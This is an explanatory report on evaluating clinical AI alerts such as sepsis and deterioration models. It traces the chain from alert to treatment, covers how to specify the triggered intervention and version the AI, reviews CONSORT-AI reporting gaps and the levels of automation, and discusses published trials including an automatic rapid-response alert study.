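# Measuring the care that follows a clinical AI's recommendation: the triggered intervention, adherence, time to treatment and fair comparison of AI versions

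## From an AI output to a treated patient: the steps that have to be measured

Hospitals increasingly use prediction models to estimate a patient's risk of events such as sepsis, cardiac arrest or sudden transfer to intensive care. A model turns vital signs and laboratory results already in the patient's record into a score, and when the score passes a preset threshold, a nurse or doctor receives an alert. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 731 American hospitals were using the second version of one such product, the Epic Sepsis Model, in August 2025, and that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first.

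An alert helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it in time with a treatment that works, so an evaluator has to follow the patient from the score to the treatment and on to the outcome. The evaluator assesses an AI version, which is one identifiable combination of model, alert threshold and display. Lowering the threshold or moving the alert from a side tab to a pop-up window creates a new version, because it changes which alerts clinicians see or how they see them.

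### A patient with sepsis on a surgical ward

In an invented case, a woman of 67 is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 02:00 a nurse records a temperature of 38.6°C and a heart rate of 118. At 02:15 the model rescores her and the score crosses the threshold for sepsis, the life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The hospital has agreed that a doctor should then examine the patient, and that a nurse should take blood cultures and, unless the doctor finds a better explanation, give intravenous antibiotics. This care is the triggered intervention, and the care pathway is the ordered steps that lead to it, with a responsible person and a time limit for each.

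Time to treatment is the interval from a defined clock start to the delivery of the intervention. For example, a patient shows the first abnormal signs at 02:00, and the AI issues an alert at 02:15. If each step goes well, the nurse opens the alert at 02:40, the doctor decides to treat at 03:05 and enters the order at 03:20, and the patient receives the first dose at 04:10. Her time to treatment is 1 hour 55 minutes counted from the alert, or 2 hours 10 minutes counted from the first abnormal signs.

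The woman does have sepsis, so the output was correct. It could still have changed nothing.

An AI alert may come too late to add anything. Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each of four health systems so that the second version of Epic's sepsis model caught 60% of sepsis cases. They then measured how long before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture the alerts appeared. The median lead ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the four systems. At Oregon Health & Science University, the lower quartile was zero, so the alert gained no time for about a quarter of the correctly flagged patients.

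An alert may also go unread. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning sepsis alert, has an unusually good record on this step. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS generated 31,591 alerts across five hospitals and that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. They evaluated 53% of all alerts within one hour and 73% within three hours. Most sepsis studies provide less information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a 2026 systematic review, found that researchers are inconsistent even in how they address who receives the alert.

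A doctor who does read the recommendation may reasonably doubt it. At the 60% threshold, only 13% to 26% of the patients Epic's model flagged had sepsis. The doctor in our example might attribute the fever to the operation and decide to wait. This would count as non-adherence, because adherence means that the clinician considers the recommendation and decides to follow it.

Execution means that the patient receives what the clinician decided on. It can fail after a decision to treat because the cannula has come out, the night pharmacy does not stock the drug, or the patient refuses. Delivery requires both adherence and execution.

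Patients can also go untreated because staff are scarce, and the AI version may contribute by flagging more people than the staff can treat. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of requesting a service unprompted and a 60% chance once flagged. Flagging 40 of them produces 30 expected requests (24 from the flagged group and 6 from the rest). If the service has room for ten and fills its places at random, two in three requests fail, and the people who need the service most are as likely to be turned away as anyone else. The same arithmetic applies to a rapid-response team that receives more calls than it can answer.

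Finally, the antibiotic may arrive and make no difference, because the bacterium is resistant or because an attentive nurse would have had the woman treated by 04:10 anyway. The scoping review *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a trial by Scott and colleagues that shows how this can look across many patients. The hospitals switched on a visible septic-shock alert in random order. Early sepsis treatment reached 39.0% of patients in one condition and 38.9% in the other. The alert had no material effect on time to antibiotic or, as should be expected when treatment hardly changes, on shock.

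Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, studied 164,761 admissions to three Korean hospitals before and after a ward alert was introduced. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and in-hospital deaths by 15%. But the hospitals did not require staff to respond to the alert, and the researchers did not measure whether staff acknowledged or followed it. Antibiotic escalation came 2.6 hours sooner after an alert, a difference consistent with chance (p = 0.523). Without measurements of the steps between alert and outcome, it is hard to tell whether the alerts saved lives through some other action or something else improved between the two periods.

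### Use, decision and treatment in symbols

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, give this chain a compact notation. Each patient has five variables:

- **M**, model use: 1 if the recommendation entered the clinician's decision-making, 0 if not. Having the software installed is not enough.
- **R**, recommendation: 1 if the predicted risk is at or above the threshold τ, 0 if below.
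- **D**, intended decision: 1 if the clinician means to treat.
- **A**, treatment received: 1 if the patient gets it.
- **Y**, outcome, such as death within 28 days.

These variables distinguish the three failures on the ward. When the alert goes unread, R = 1 but M = 0. When the doctor decides to wait, R = 1 and M = 1 but D = 0. When the cannula is out, D = 1 but A = 0. An evaluator who has only R and A, as is usual with routine records, sees a recommendation and no treatment in all three cases and cannot tell them apart. The evaluator can just as easily credit the AI with a treatment it did not influence. If the doctor never saw the alert and gave antibiotics on her own judgement, R and A are both 1, but this recommendation–treatment agreement is not due to the AI.

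Three rates summarise the chain across a population:

- use, π = P(M = 1)
- adherence, α = P(D = R, given M = 1)
- execution, β = P(A = D)

α counts every match between decision and recommendation, including patients for whom the model recommended nothing and the clinician did nothing. Suppose clinicians consider the output for 1,000 patients, the model recommends treatment for 50, and the clinicians treat no one. Their decisions match the recommendations for the other 950 patients, so α is 95% even though they followed none of the recommendations to treat.

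The notation does not record time to treatment. A is 1 whether the antibiotic arrives after one hour or nine, unless the evaluator defines A with a time limit ("received within three hours of the alert"). Yang and colleagues also assume that the model affects the outcome only through the treatment received. If an alert helps a patient by leading nurses to check on them more often, their framework does not account for that benefit.

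### Five strategies that could all pass for a comparison of AI with usual care

Yang and colleagues then ask what exactly an evaluation compares. They define five strategies, one without the model and four with it.

| Strategy | Recommendation considered? | Clinician's decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| g0, no-model care | No | Own judgement | Subject to real constraints |
| g1 | Yes | Always as recommended | Always complete |
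| g2 | Yes | May modify the recommendation | Always complete |
| g3 | Yes | Always as recommended | Subject to real constraints |
| g4 | Yes | May modify the recommendation | Subject to real constraints |

The value of a strategy, V(g), is the expected outcome if the whole target population received care under it. The effect of one strategy relative to another is the difference between their values.

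"AI-guided care versus usual care" therefore has at least four meanings, and they can give different answers. If the night pharmacy is slow, it is equally slow for patients under g0 and g4, so V(g4) − V(g0) is the effect of adding the AI to the hospital as it stands. Under g1 every intended dose arrives, so V(g1) − V(g0) also includes the effect of repairing the pharmacy, and a reader could easily credit the whole difference to the model. A hospital deciding whether to switch on an alert with its present staff needs the comparison of g4 with g0. Comparing g4 with g2 shows whether better delivery would be worth paying for once the alert is running.

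The term "usual care" is also imprecise. Once a hospital has introduced a model, its usual care may include both patients whose clinicians used the output and patients whose clinicians did not, and that mix is not g0.

None of the four model-guided strategies, including g1, is best by definition. A clinician who overrides a bad recommendation helps the patient, and a patient who never receives an unnecessary drug may be better off.

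Naming g2 or g4 is still not quite enough, because "may modify" does not specify who modifies what. Yang and colleagues show this with an illustrative calculation. The model recommends treatment for everyone in a population split equally into groups H and L, and every decision is executed, so β = 1. Treatment lowers the risk of a bad outcome by 20 percentage points in group H and does nothing in group L. Clinicians follow the recommendation for 90% of group H and 50% of group L under the first strategy, and for 50% of H and 90% of L under the second, so overall adherence is 70% under both.

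In a population of 1,000, the first strategy treats 450 of the 500 patients in group H and prevents 90 bad outcomes. The second treats 250 of them and prevents 50. The treatments in group L prevent none. So the strategies differ by 40 outcomes per 1,000 patients, or 4 percentage points:

½ × (0.9 − 0.5) × (−0.20) + ½ × (0.5 − 0.9) × 0 = −0.04

An evaluator who reported only "adherence 70%, execution 100%" would have described the two identically. A usable description must include which patients the clinicians treat.

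### Why accuracy on past data does not give the benefit

Developers usually support a new model with accuracy figures from past patients, such as sensitivity (the share of true cases the model flags). *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu, 2020) was an early account of what a hospital can and cannot learn about benefit from such figures.

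Their argument starts from a model that makes one prediction per patient, tested on records from a time when nobody received the intervention. A true positive is then a patient whom the model would have flagged and who went on to have the bad outcome. The alert can prevent no more outcomes than there are true positives, so their number is an upper bound on the benefit. To get from the bound to an estimate one needs the risk ratio ρ, the risk with the intervention divided by the risk without it. If ρ is the same for every patient,

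outcomes prevented = (1 − ρ) × true positives.

With ρ = 0.5, a model with 100 true positives prevents 50 outcomes and a model with 80 prevents 40. As long as both models have the same ρ, we can rank them without knowing its value, which is why people often treat sensitivity as a measure of usefulness.

Two models with the same sensitivity can differ in how much they benefit patients. Schuler and colleagues imagine two models that each have 100 true positives and 100 missed cases. The first finds patients who are already too ill to respond to treatment and the second finds patients who would respond, so nearly all the benefit comes from the second.

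Alert systems that rescore patients every hour add a further difficulty. Once a real alert has led to treatment, the patient's later course changes, and old records no longer show what the model would have met. Schuler and colleagues illustrated the gap with a simulation in which "patients" drift along a line towards a bad outcome and an intervention pushes them back, though too weakly if they have already gathered speed. At an alert threshold of 0.2 the past data contained 702 true positives, and a simulated trial prevented 606 outcomes. At a threshold of 0.4 there were 348 true positives and 74 prevented outcomes. The stricter threshold kept about half of the true positives and lost almost nine-tenths of the benefit, presumably because its alerts came later. (Chance plays some part in these figures: at the strictest threshold the trial prevented 27 outcomes against a supposed ceiling of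 13.)

More recent work also accounts for hospital capacity. Chan and colleagues ran a simulation calibrated to data from a sepsis warning system at eight New York hospitals. They compared models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model with an AUC of 0.806 served up to 22.8% more true cases than one with 0.826 when each ran at its best threshold. AUC averages over all thresholds, but a hospital with limited staff will use only some of them.

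A hospital can avoid relying on old records by silent running, in which the AI produces and stores outputs that no clinician sees. This is a sound way to check local accuracy and estimate how many alerts staff would face, although the number depends on how repeat alerts are handled. Schuler and colleagues applied one deterioration model to a large set of hospital stays at a threshold of 2%. They found 1,272,158 alerts when they counted every hour above the threshold, but 131,296 when they counted only each patient's first.

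Silent running stops at R, however. No clinician considers the output, so M is 0 for everyone, and the stored data contain no decision or treatment that the AI influenced. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, therefore recommend silent running only for questions of local validity, and say that showing an improvement in outcomes generally requires a causal design, ideally a randomised one. They also note that once the alerts go live, treatment that prevents the predicted outcome makes the model's predictions look less accurate, so the model appears to perform worse as the care that follows its alerts improves.

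Even a randomised trial needs a defined intervention, and Schuler and colleagues observed that many developers never consider which intervention their model will trigger. Until the intervention is defined, ρ is undefined too. The same sepsis alert might lead to antibiotics within the hour on one ward and repeat vital signs on another, with a different ρ for each.

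## Writing down the intervention that the AI triggers

Hospital staff and evaluators can agree on a written specification, about a page long, of what an alert should lead to before the evaluation starts. If they write it afterwards, they already know what care the patients received and can easily choose time limits and exceptions that fit that care.

The Template for Intervention Description and Replication (TIDieR), a checklist developed mainly for non-drug treatments, is a good basis for describing the intervention. According to *Getting messier with TIDieR*, researchers often describe such treatments incompletely, so others risk delivering them wrongly or not at all. *Self-management interventions for skin care in people with a spinal cord injury* lists the twelve items: name, rationale, materials, procedures, provider, mode of delivery, place, timing and amount, tailoring, modifications,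 plans for checking delivery, and actual delivery. An evaluator can complete ten of these in advance, but can complete modifications and actual delivery only after the evaluation ends.

None of the twelve items covers what triggers the intervention, what happens when nobody responds, or what the comparison group receives, so a specification for a clinical AI needs to add all three.

### What the page has to settle

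The page should begin by defining the output that triggers the care. "High risk of sepsis" is too vague, because with hourly rescoring the same patient may cross the threshold several times in a night. The evaluators need to specify the threshold, decide whether a second crossing counts as a new alert, and state which patients never trigger one, such as those already on intravenous antibiotics. They also need a rule for the hours when the model has too little data to produce a score.

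The written description should identify who receives the alert by role rather than by name, since staff change with every shift, and the role should be one that someone fills overnight. If the alert goes to "the clinical team", each member may assume that another will answer. The evaluators also record how the alert arrives and what training the recipients have had.

The required actions need to be defined just as carefully, because "assess the patient" could mean a bedside examination or a glance at the record. The page also records how far the doctor may depart from the recommendation, a design choice that has its own consequences.

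Every action needs a time limit, and all the limits should run from the same starting point. Suppose instead that the nurse has 30 minutes from the alert to call the doctor, and the doctor has 30 minutes from the call to arrive. If the nurse calls after 90 minutes and the doctor arrives 25 minutes later, the doctor has met the limit even though the patient has waited 115 minutes.

The written description of the intervention should list the resources it uses, because the evaluation tests those too. If a hospital pays for an additional night nurse during the trial, the result reflects the combined effect of the alert and the nurse. Another hospital that buys only the software may see less benefit.

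Permitted exceptions are the easiest entry to abuse. Suppose that after 100 alerts the staff treat 60 patients, leave 25 untreated for a reason on the agreed list, and leave 15 untreated without one. They have treated 60 of the 75 patients whom the pathway required them to treat, or 80%. If the evaluators could add exceptions afterwards and excused ten of the 15, the figure would rise to 60 of 65, or 92%, with no change in anyone's care. A doctor who delays treatment under a permitted exception has kept to the pathway but has not adhered to the recommendation.

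The page must also say who takes over when nobody responds, and after how long. Otherwise an unopened alert simply stays unopened.

The last entry is the comparison group. "Usual care" might include a paper screening chart, an older alert or a sepsis nurse, and each would affect how much the new AI could help. The evaluators should also state whether the AI runs silently for the comparison patients and whether any clinician could see its scores.

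### A specification for a sepsis alert

The page below covers the surgical ward from the earlier example. The clinical values are invented, and a real hospital would take them from its own sepsis protocol. Numbers in brackets refer to TIDieR items.

| Entry | Specification |
|---|---|
| Name (1) | Ward sepsis alert with two-hour antibiotic pathway |
| Rationale (2) | Earlier antibiotics for adults who develop sepsis after surgery |
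| Place (7) | Six adult surgical wards, day and night |
| Versions in force | AI version A (model 2.1, threshold 1.0, display 1.0); pathway 1.0; from 1 March |
| Trigger | Risk score of 0.30 or higher. A further crossing counts as a new alert only after 24 hours. No alert for patients on intravenous antibiotics or in end-of-life care. If the model cannot produce a score, nurses rely on the usual screening chart |
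| Recipient and display (5, 6) | The patient's nurse, by pop-up in the record and phone message |
| Materials and training (3) | Antibiotic guide on each ward; 30-minute session for all nurses and doctors before the start |
| Actions (4) | Nurse opens the alert, repeats vital signs, calls the ward doctor and takes blood cultures. Doctor examines the patient at the bedside and records "treat" or "do not treat". If "treat", nurse gives the first intravenous dose |
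| Time limits, all from the alert (8) | Nurse opens alert: 30 minutes. Doctor records decision: 60 minutes. Patient receives first dose: 120 minutes |
| Resources | Existing staff only; first-choice antibiotics in every ward cupboard |
| Tailoring and exceptions (9) | Doctor chooses another drug in case of allergy. No antibiotic if the doctor records a more likely cause or the patient refuses |
| No response | Alert unopened at 30 minutes: system alerts the nurse in charge. No decision at 60 minutes: nurse in charge calls the rapid-response team |
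| Comparison group | Six similar wards with the same screening chart, antibiotic guide, drug stock and staffing. The AI runs silently. No alert and no time limits |
| Checks on delivery (11) | Alert log, order system and drug administration record; monthly review |
| Complete afterwards (10, 12) | Changes to the pathway; care that patients actually received |

Every step of the 67-year-old woman's care was on time by the standards on this page. The nurse opened the alert after 25 minutes and the doctor decided after 50. The first dose reached her after 115 minutes, and a further ten-minute delay at the drug cupboard would have made it late.

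The page also shows that the planned comparison can't separate the alert's effect on deaths from the effect of the deadlines, because the alert wards have both and the comparison wards have neither. To measure what the alert adds by itself, a hospital would have to give the comparison wards a deadline too, perhaps two hours from when a nurse or doctor first suspects sepsis.

A draft is worth testing before anyone signs it. If the AI is already running silently, a nurse and a doctor can go through last week's stored alerts and decide what the draft would have required them to do for each one. The cases they disagree on show where the wording is still imprecise.

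### What "clinicians were notified" leaves open

A trial report could reduce the whole page to one sentence, such as "Clinicians were notified when the model predicted sepsis." That sentence may be true, but the table shows how much a reader with later questions could learn from it.

| Later question | Answer from the full page | Answer from "clinicians were notified" |
|---|---|---|
| A patient received antibiotics 115 minutes after the alert. Was that on time? | Yes, by five minutes | Unknown: there is no limit and no clock start |
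| Nobody opened an alert for three hours. Did the pathway fail? | Yes, and the nurse in charge should have had the alert after 30 minutes | Unknown: sending the message may have been the whole intervention |
| The doctor examined the patient and decided to wait. Was that allowed? | Yes, if the doctor recorded a more likely cause | Unknown |
| A score crossed the threshold twice in one night. How many patients should have had antibiotics? | One, after one alert | One, but perhaps after two alerts |
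| Two wards gave antibiotics to very different shares of flagged patients. Did they run the same intervention? | Yes, and they delivered it differently | Unknown: one ward may have understood the alert as a request to repeat vital signs |
| What did the comparison group go without? | The visible alert and the deadlines | Unknown |

Better data does not make up for a vague description of the intervention. Even if a hospital has a time stamp for every dose, it cannot tell whether a dose was late without an agreed time limit.

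The difference between the full page and the vague sentence matters most when a trial finds no benefit. With the full page, the evaluators can find the step at which care failed. They have reason to doubt the treatment itself only if patients received everything on time and did no better. The vague sentence gives them no agreed standard for finding out why the alert did not help.

### Version numbers and dates

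A specification describes the care on the day its authors sign it. Hospitals then lower thresholds, vendors update models, and someone moves the alert to a less irritating place on the screen. The model, threshold, display and pathway therefore each need a version number and a date of change. A log for the sepsis alert might look like this:

| Date | Change | AI version | Pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
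| 1 March | Start: model 2.1, threshold 1.0 (score 0.30), display 1.0 (pop-up) | A | 1.0 |
| 12 April | Threshold 1.1: score lowered to 0.25 | B | 1.0 |
| 3 May | Pathway 2.0: nurses may give the first dose before the doctor arrives | B | 2.0 |
| 20 June | Display 2.0: side tab replaces pop-up | C | 2.0 |

The change on 3 May did not alter the AI version, but it could affect time to treatment more than the other changes do. An evaluator who compared March with July and knew only the AI versions would attribute any effect of the nurses' new authority to version C. With the log, the evaluator can also compare the weeks just before and just after 3 May, when the pathway changed under the same AI version. This comparison is a useful check but not proof, because other things may also have changed in those weeks.

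Version labels work less well for language models. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, note that "GPT-4" covers several releases that perform differently, and that developers may update a model without a public record of the change. The output also depends on the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and the temperature (a setting that controls how much its answers vary). The paper cites a simulation with four emergency cases in which GPT-4o's leading diagnosis was correct 100% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 89.4% at a temperature of 1. A log for such a system should therefore list the exact release, dates of use, means of access, system prompt, settings and any other components, such as a document search. A change to any of these makes a new AI version, even if the product keeps its name.

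### What the reporting guidelines require

SPIRIT is the guideline for writing a randomised trial's protocol, and CONSORT is the guideline for reporting the trial afterwards. Both gained an extension for AI in 2020. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sets out SPIRIT-AI, and *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI. The general CONSORT checklist changed in 2025, and *CONSORT 2025 expanded checklist* (Hopewell, Chan and Collins, 2025) breaks each of its items into detailed points.

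| Item | What the researchers must state |
|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI 5(i); SPIRIT-AI 11a(i) | The version of the algorithm, whether earlier supporting studies used the same one, and what changed between versions. The report also states whether the version changed during the trial |
| CONSORT-AI 5(v); SPIRIT-AI 11a(v) | The output, such as a probability, a recommended action or an alarm |
| CONSORT-AI 5(vi); SPIRIT-AI 11a(vi) | How the output contributes to decisions, including later interventions that can affect outcomes, the thresholds for them, and the users' training |
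| CONSORT 2025, 13 | The intervention and the comparator, in enough detail for others to replicate them |
| CONSORT 2025, 24a | The intervention and comparator as staff actually delivered them, including who did so and whether they delivered them as intended |
| CONSORT 2025, 24b | Other care that each group received during the trial |

Item 5(vi) comes closest to the specification above. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with a system that estimates the probability of skin cancer. Its evaluators should state what a positive result leads to, such as removal of the lesion, and the probability threshold for that action, such as 80%. They should also report any difference between how clinicians made decisions and how the protocol intended them to. Cruz Rivera and colleagues give the same example for protocols but leave out this last requirement, because clinicians have not yet made any decisions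 when the protocol is written.

The AI extensions do not require a version number for the display or the pathway. A change to the pathway during a trial falls under item 10 of the general CONSORT 2025 checklist, which covers important changes to the interventions, including when and why they were made.

Hopewell and colleagues' points for item 13 match much of the one-page specification. Researchers should describe usual care when it is the comparator and say whether the intervention group also received it. Where appropriate, they should define in advance which participants count as treated as planned. This guards against late exceptions like those that raised the figure from 80% to 92%.

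CONSORT item 24a uses "adherence" for participants who follow the intervention and "fidelity" for care providers who deliver it as intended. The participants in a sepsis trial are usually the patients, so a doctor's decision to override the alert would be reported under fidelity rather than adherence, as would a nurse's inability to place a cannula. Separating the doctor's decision from its execution therefore requires two figures under that one heading.

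The specification also determines which care belongs under item 24a and which under 24b. On the surgical wards, blood cultures are part of the triggered intervention and intravenous fluids are not. If doctors on the alert wards also give more fluids, that is concomitant care, meaning treatment that patients receive alongside the intervention. The EQUATOR Network's *Concomitant Care* explains that unequal use of such care between groups can affect the outcome, and that readers need to know about it particularly when a trial is not fully blinded. A trial of a visible alert can hardly blind the doctors who respond to it. The same guidance cites a review in which 71% of 164 cardiovascular trials reported other treatments inadequately. An alert may legitimately help patients by prompting additional fluids, but readers who don't know about the fluids will attribute their benefit to the antibiotics.

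CONSORT-AI was published in 2020, before the current CONSORT checklist of 2025. Its item 5(i) is numbered after item 5 of CONSORT 2010, the description of interventions, which became item 13 in 2025. Moher, Boutron and colleagues write in *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials* that the 2025 checklists include critical items from TIDieR and supersede all earlier versions, and that the group responsible plans to approach the developers of existing extensions about updating them. In August 2026 the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* listed no revision of CONSORT-AI, although one could be under way without an entry there. Until a revision appears, researchers have to use the 2020 items alongside the 2025 checklist and match the numbers themselves.

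### What published trials report

A 2024 systematic review checked 65 randomised trials of medical AI, all published after the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline, against the guideline's items. All of the trials reported how the AI's output contributed to decisions, but only 20% reported the algorithm version. For the other 80%, a later reader may be unable to tell whether the AI now on sale is the one the researchers tested.

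Newer reviews differ on how often reports state the AI version. Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025), in *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, found it in 12 of 19 trial reports (63%) and 11 of 21 protocols (52%). Ko and colleagues found full reporting in 17 of 74 reports on generative AI (23%). They split this item into several questions, such as whether the version changed during the trial, and counted a report only if it answered every applicable question. A report that only named the model received partial credit. The reviews covered different kinds of AI and scored reports differently, so the percentages do not show whether reporting is getting better or worse.

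The share of reports that adequately explain how the AI's output contributed to decisions also varies. Zhong and colleagues found an adequate explanation in 14 of 19 reports. Ko and colleagues, again scoring more strictly, found one in about half of the reports to which the item applied. These included all 23 reports on tools for clinicians but only 6 of the 38 on tools for patients and other laypeople.

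A score of 100% does not show how many patients received the recommended care. Researchers satisfy the item by describing how care was organized, for example that the ward doctor received the alert, had training in its use and decided whether to give antibiotics. That description would be accurate whether the doctors treated 10% or 90% of flagged patients, and whether the first dose took one hour or nine. Liu and colleagues do want researchers to report departures from the intended decision-making, but a team can't report them if it never compared decisions with the protocol.

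To report how often an intervention was delivered, researchers need a count of the patients who should have received it, a count of those who did, and a time limit. Item 22a of CONSORT 2025 covers part of this, the number of participants in each group who received the intended intervention. That number depends on what the researchers wrote down as the intervention. A patient whose alert nobody opened has received the intervention if it was defined as the alert, but not if it was defined as an antibiotic within two hours and she didn't get one in that time.

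## Deciding how much freedom to leave the clinician

The specification for the surgical ward leaves the doctor free to decide against antibiotics if she records a more likely cause of the fever. The hospital could have given her more or less freedom by setting up the alert differently, and there are four ways to do so. With information only, the nurse and doctor see a sepsis risk of 0.34 and decide for themselves what to do. With a recommendation, the alert also proposes blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. With a pre-filled order, the drug and dose are already on the screen for the doctor to accept or decline. With automatic action, the computer sends the order to the pharmacy or calls a team without needing anyone's approval.

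A pre-filled order can be opt-in or opt-out. An opt-in order waits until a clinician accepts it, while an opt-out order goes ahead unless a clinician rejects it. If the doctor is in the operating theatre for two hours, a patient with a pre-filled antibiotic order waits for the drug under an opt-in design and gets it without review under an opt-out design.

The table shows what one would expect from each arrangement.

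| Arrangement | Variation in care | Correction of AI errors | Workload | Carry-over to ordinary practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information only | Widest, since each clinician decides what the score calls for | Clinicians can ignore a wrong score, but also a right one | Little to click, more to think through | Easy to install; the effect depends on local habits |
| Recommendation | Narrower in which action, still wide in whether and when | Clinicians can check the proposal against the patient | A decision for every alert | Good where clinicians accept it about as often |
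| Pre-filled order | Narrow if most clinicians keep the default | Depends on whether anyone looks before the order takes effect | Less typing for a right order, more work to cancel a wrong one | Needs the same default, order system and drug stock |
| Automatic action | Narrowest, but only at the automated step | None beforehand; staff have to catch errors afterwards | Every false alarm makes work for whoever receives it | Good where a hospital will permit and staff the same automation |

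Two trials of AI that reads electrocardiograms (ECGs) show how much the effect can vary when clinicians choose what to do. In both, the AI was used to detect a low ejection fraction, meaning that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The usual next step is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. Mayo Clinic Platform reports that in the EAGLE trial, 49.6% of flagged patients had the scan when their clinicians could see the AI result, compared with 38.1% when they could not, so about half still went without a scan even with the alert. The inpatient trial *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* found that 17.1% of all patients had a scan with the AI and 17.3% without it, and deaths did not differ significantly. The trials had different patients and settings, so comparing them does not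 show why only one alert changed practice.

Automation tends to move work to other people. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine studies of AI systems in clinical use and concluded that benefit seems to depend as much on who gets the alert and what they do with it as on the model's accuracy. In one system, remote nurses reviewed hourly risk scores for 19 hospitals. In another, an automatic message alerted a pharmacist to possible sepsis, and patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0.

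DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, limits the load differently. Its system pages staff automatically about a deteriorating patient and then silences further pages about that patient for six hours. As a result, a patient who gets much worse in the second hour does not trigger a new page.

### What clinicians say about automatic action

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians in intensive care, emergency and a few other units at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, and interviewed 11. The interviewees compared two mock alerts based on a real trial, in which a model picks out infected patients who may be more likely to survive with a balanced salt solution than with ordinary saline. One alert had buttons to accept or reject the change of fluid, while the other changed the order automatically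 and let the clinician opt out.

Ten of the 11 preferred the buttons. A nurse said the buttons let the clinician "take a moment and review" which fluid suits the patient. An emergency physician complained that vital-sign data contain "a lot of garbage". That is a good argument for a human check, since a clinician may be able to spot a loose sensor just by glancing at the patient. But an intensive care physician worried that colleagues would treat the AI's output "as golden", and a doctor who accepts every order without thinking corrects no more errors than an automatic system does.

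This evidence is weak. Six of the 11 people interviewed were nurses, the two alerts also differed in their wording, and everyone saw them in the same order. Several of the researchers work on the trial that supplied the alerts. The main weakness is that the interviews recorded clinicians' preferences, and an alert they like less might still result in more patients getting the right fluid.

The clinicians in the survey were least willing to trust AI for the kinds of patients that sepsis and deterioration alerts are meant for. Of the 57 clinicians, 75% would trust AI for a stable ward patient, 47% for a deteriorating one and 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care.

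Darla and colleagues talked five physicians and advanced practice providers through a case of septic shock. The five were sceptical of AI for the first fluids and for antibiotics in an uncomplicated case, and more open to it for later, harder choices such as which drug to use to raise blood pressure. Perhaps they saw little need for help with steps they already knew. Their preferences were nearly the reverse of automating the routine steps and leaving the difficult ones to people, which can seem the natural approach. Five people are too few to settle the matter, but a hospital could easily ask its own staff the same questions before deciding what to automate.

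### An automatic call to the rapid-response team

Thomas Nahass and colleagues studied an automatic alert at RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, and published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. RWJBarnabas Health (2026), which ran the study with Rutgers researchers, summarises the results. The group uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which scores each inpatient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. When a patient enters the highest-risk category, the system alerts the rapid-response team, critical care staff who go to patients deteriorating on the wards.

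According to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, in the trade outlet Becker's, the hospitals piloted this pathway at one site, adjusted it because it was too sensitive, and set the top category at 60. They sent the text messages to the team rather than the patient's own doctor or nurse, to avoid delays and extra administrative work.

The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals and compared those treated after the system's introduction with those treated before it.

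| Among high-risk patients | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays with a rapid-response activation | 25.3% | 37.5% |
| Deaths in hospital | 23.1% | 18.6% |

After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. They could have stayed level because many of the extra visits changed little, so this result does not prove that earlier bedside evaluation prevents unnecessary transfers, although Pennic (2026) takes it as proof in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*.

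Only the message was automatic. The team was still not activated in 62.5% of high-risk stays after the change, so the message evidently did not commit the team to a visit. When the team did come, its members decided on the treatment. An evaluator therefore has to describe the clinician's freedom separately for each step of the pathway, because the call may be automatic even when the later steps are not.

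A before-and-after comparison also makes it hard to tell how much of the fall in deaths the alert caused. The odds of death fell by 24% based on the raw percentages and by 18% after adjustment, which suggests that the later patients were already somewhat less ill. Adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers measured. According to Becker's, the group was also still finishing its move to Epic's record system in 2024, the year the alert went live across its hospitals.

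A rough calculation suggests that the additional team visits do not fully explain the drop in deaths. Per 1,000 high-risk stays, 122 more had an activation and, using the adjusted odds, there were about 33 fewer deaths. If the additional activations had prevented all of those deaths, more than one in four would have saved a life, which seems too many. The team may also have reached other patients sooner, or ward staff may have become more watchful. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and text messages to the team, so a hospital that adopted only the messages would be adopting only part of what they studied.

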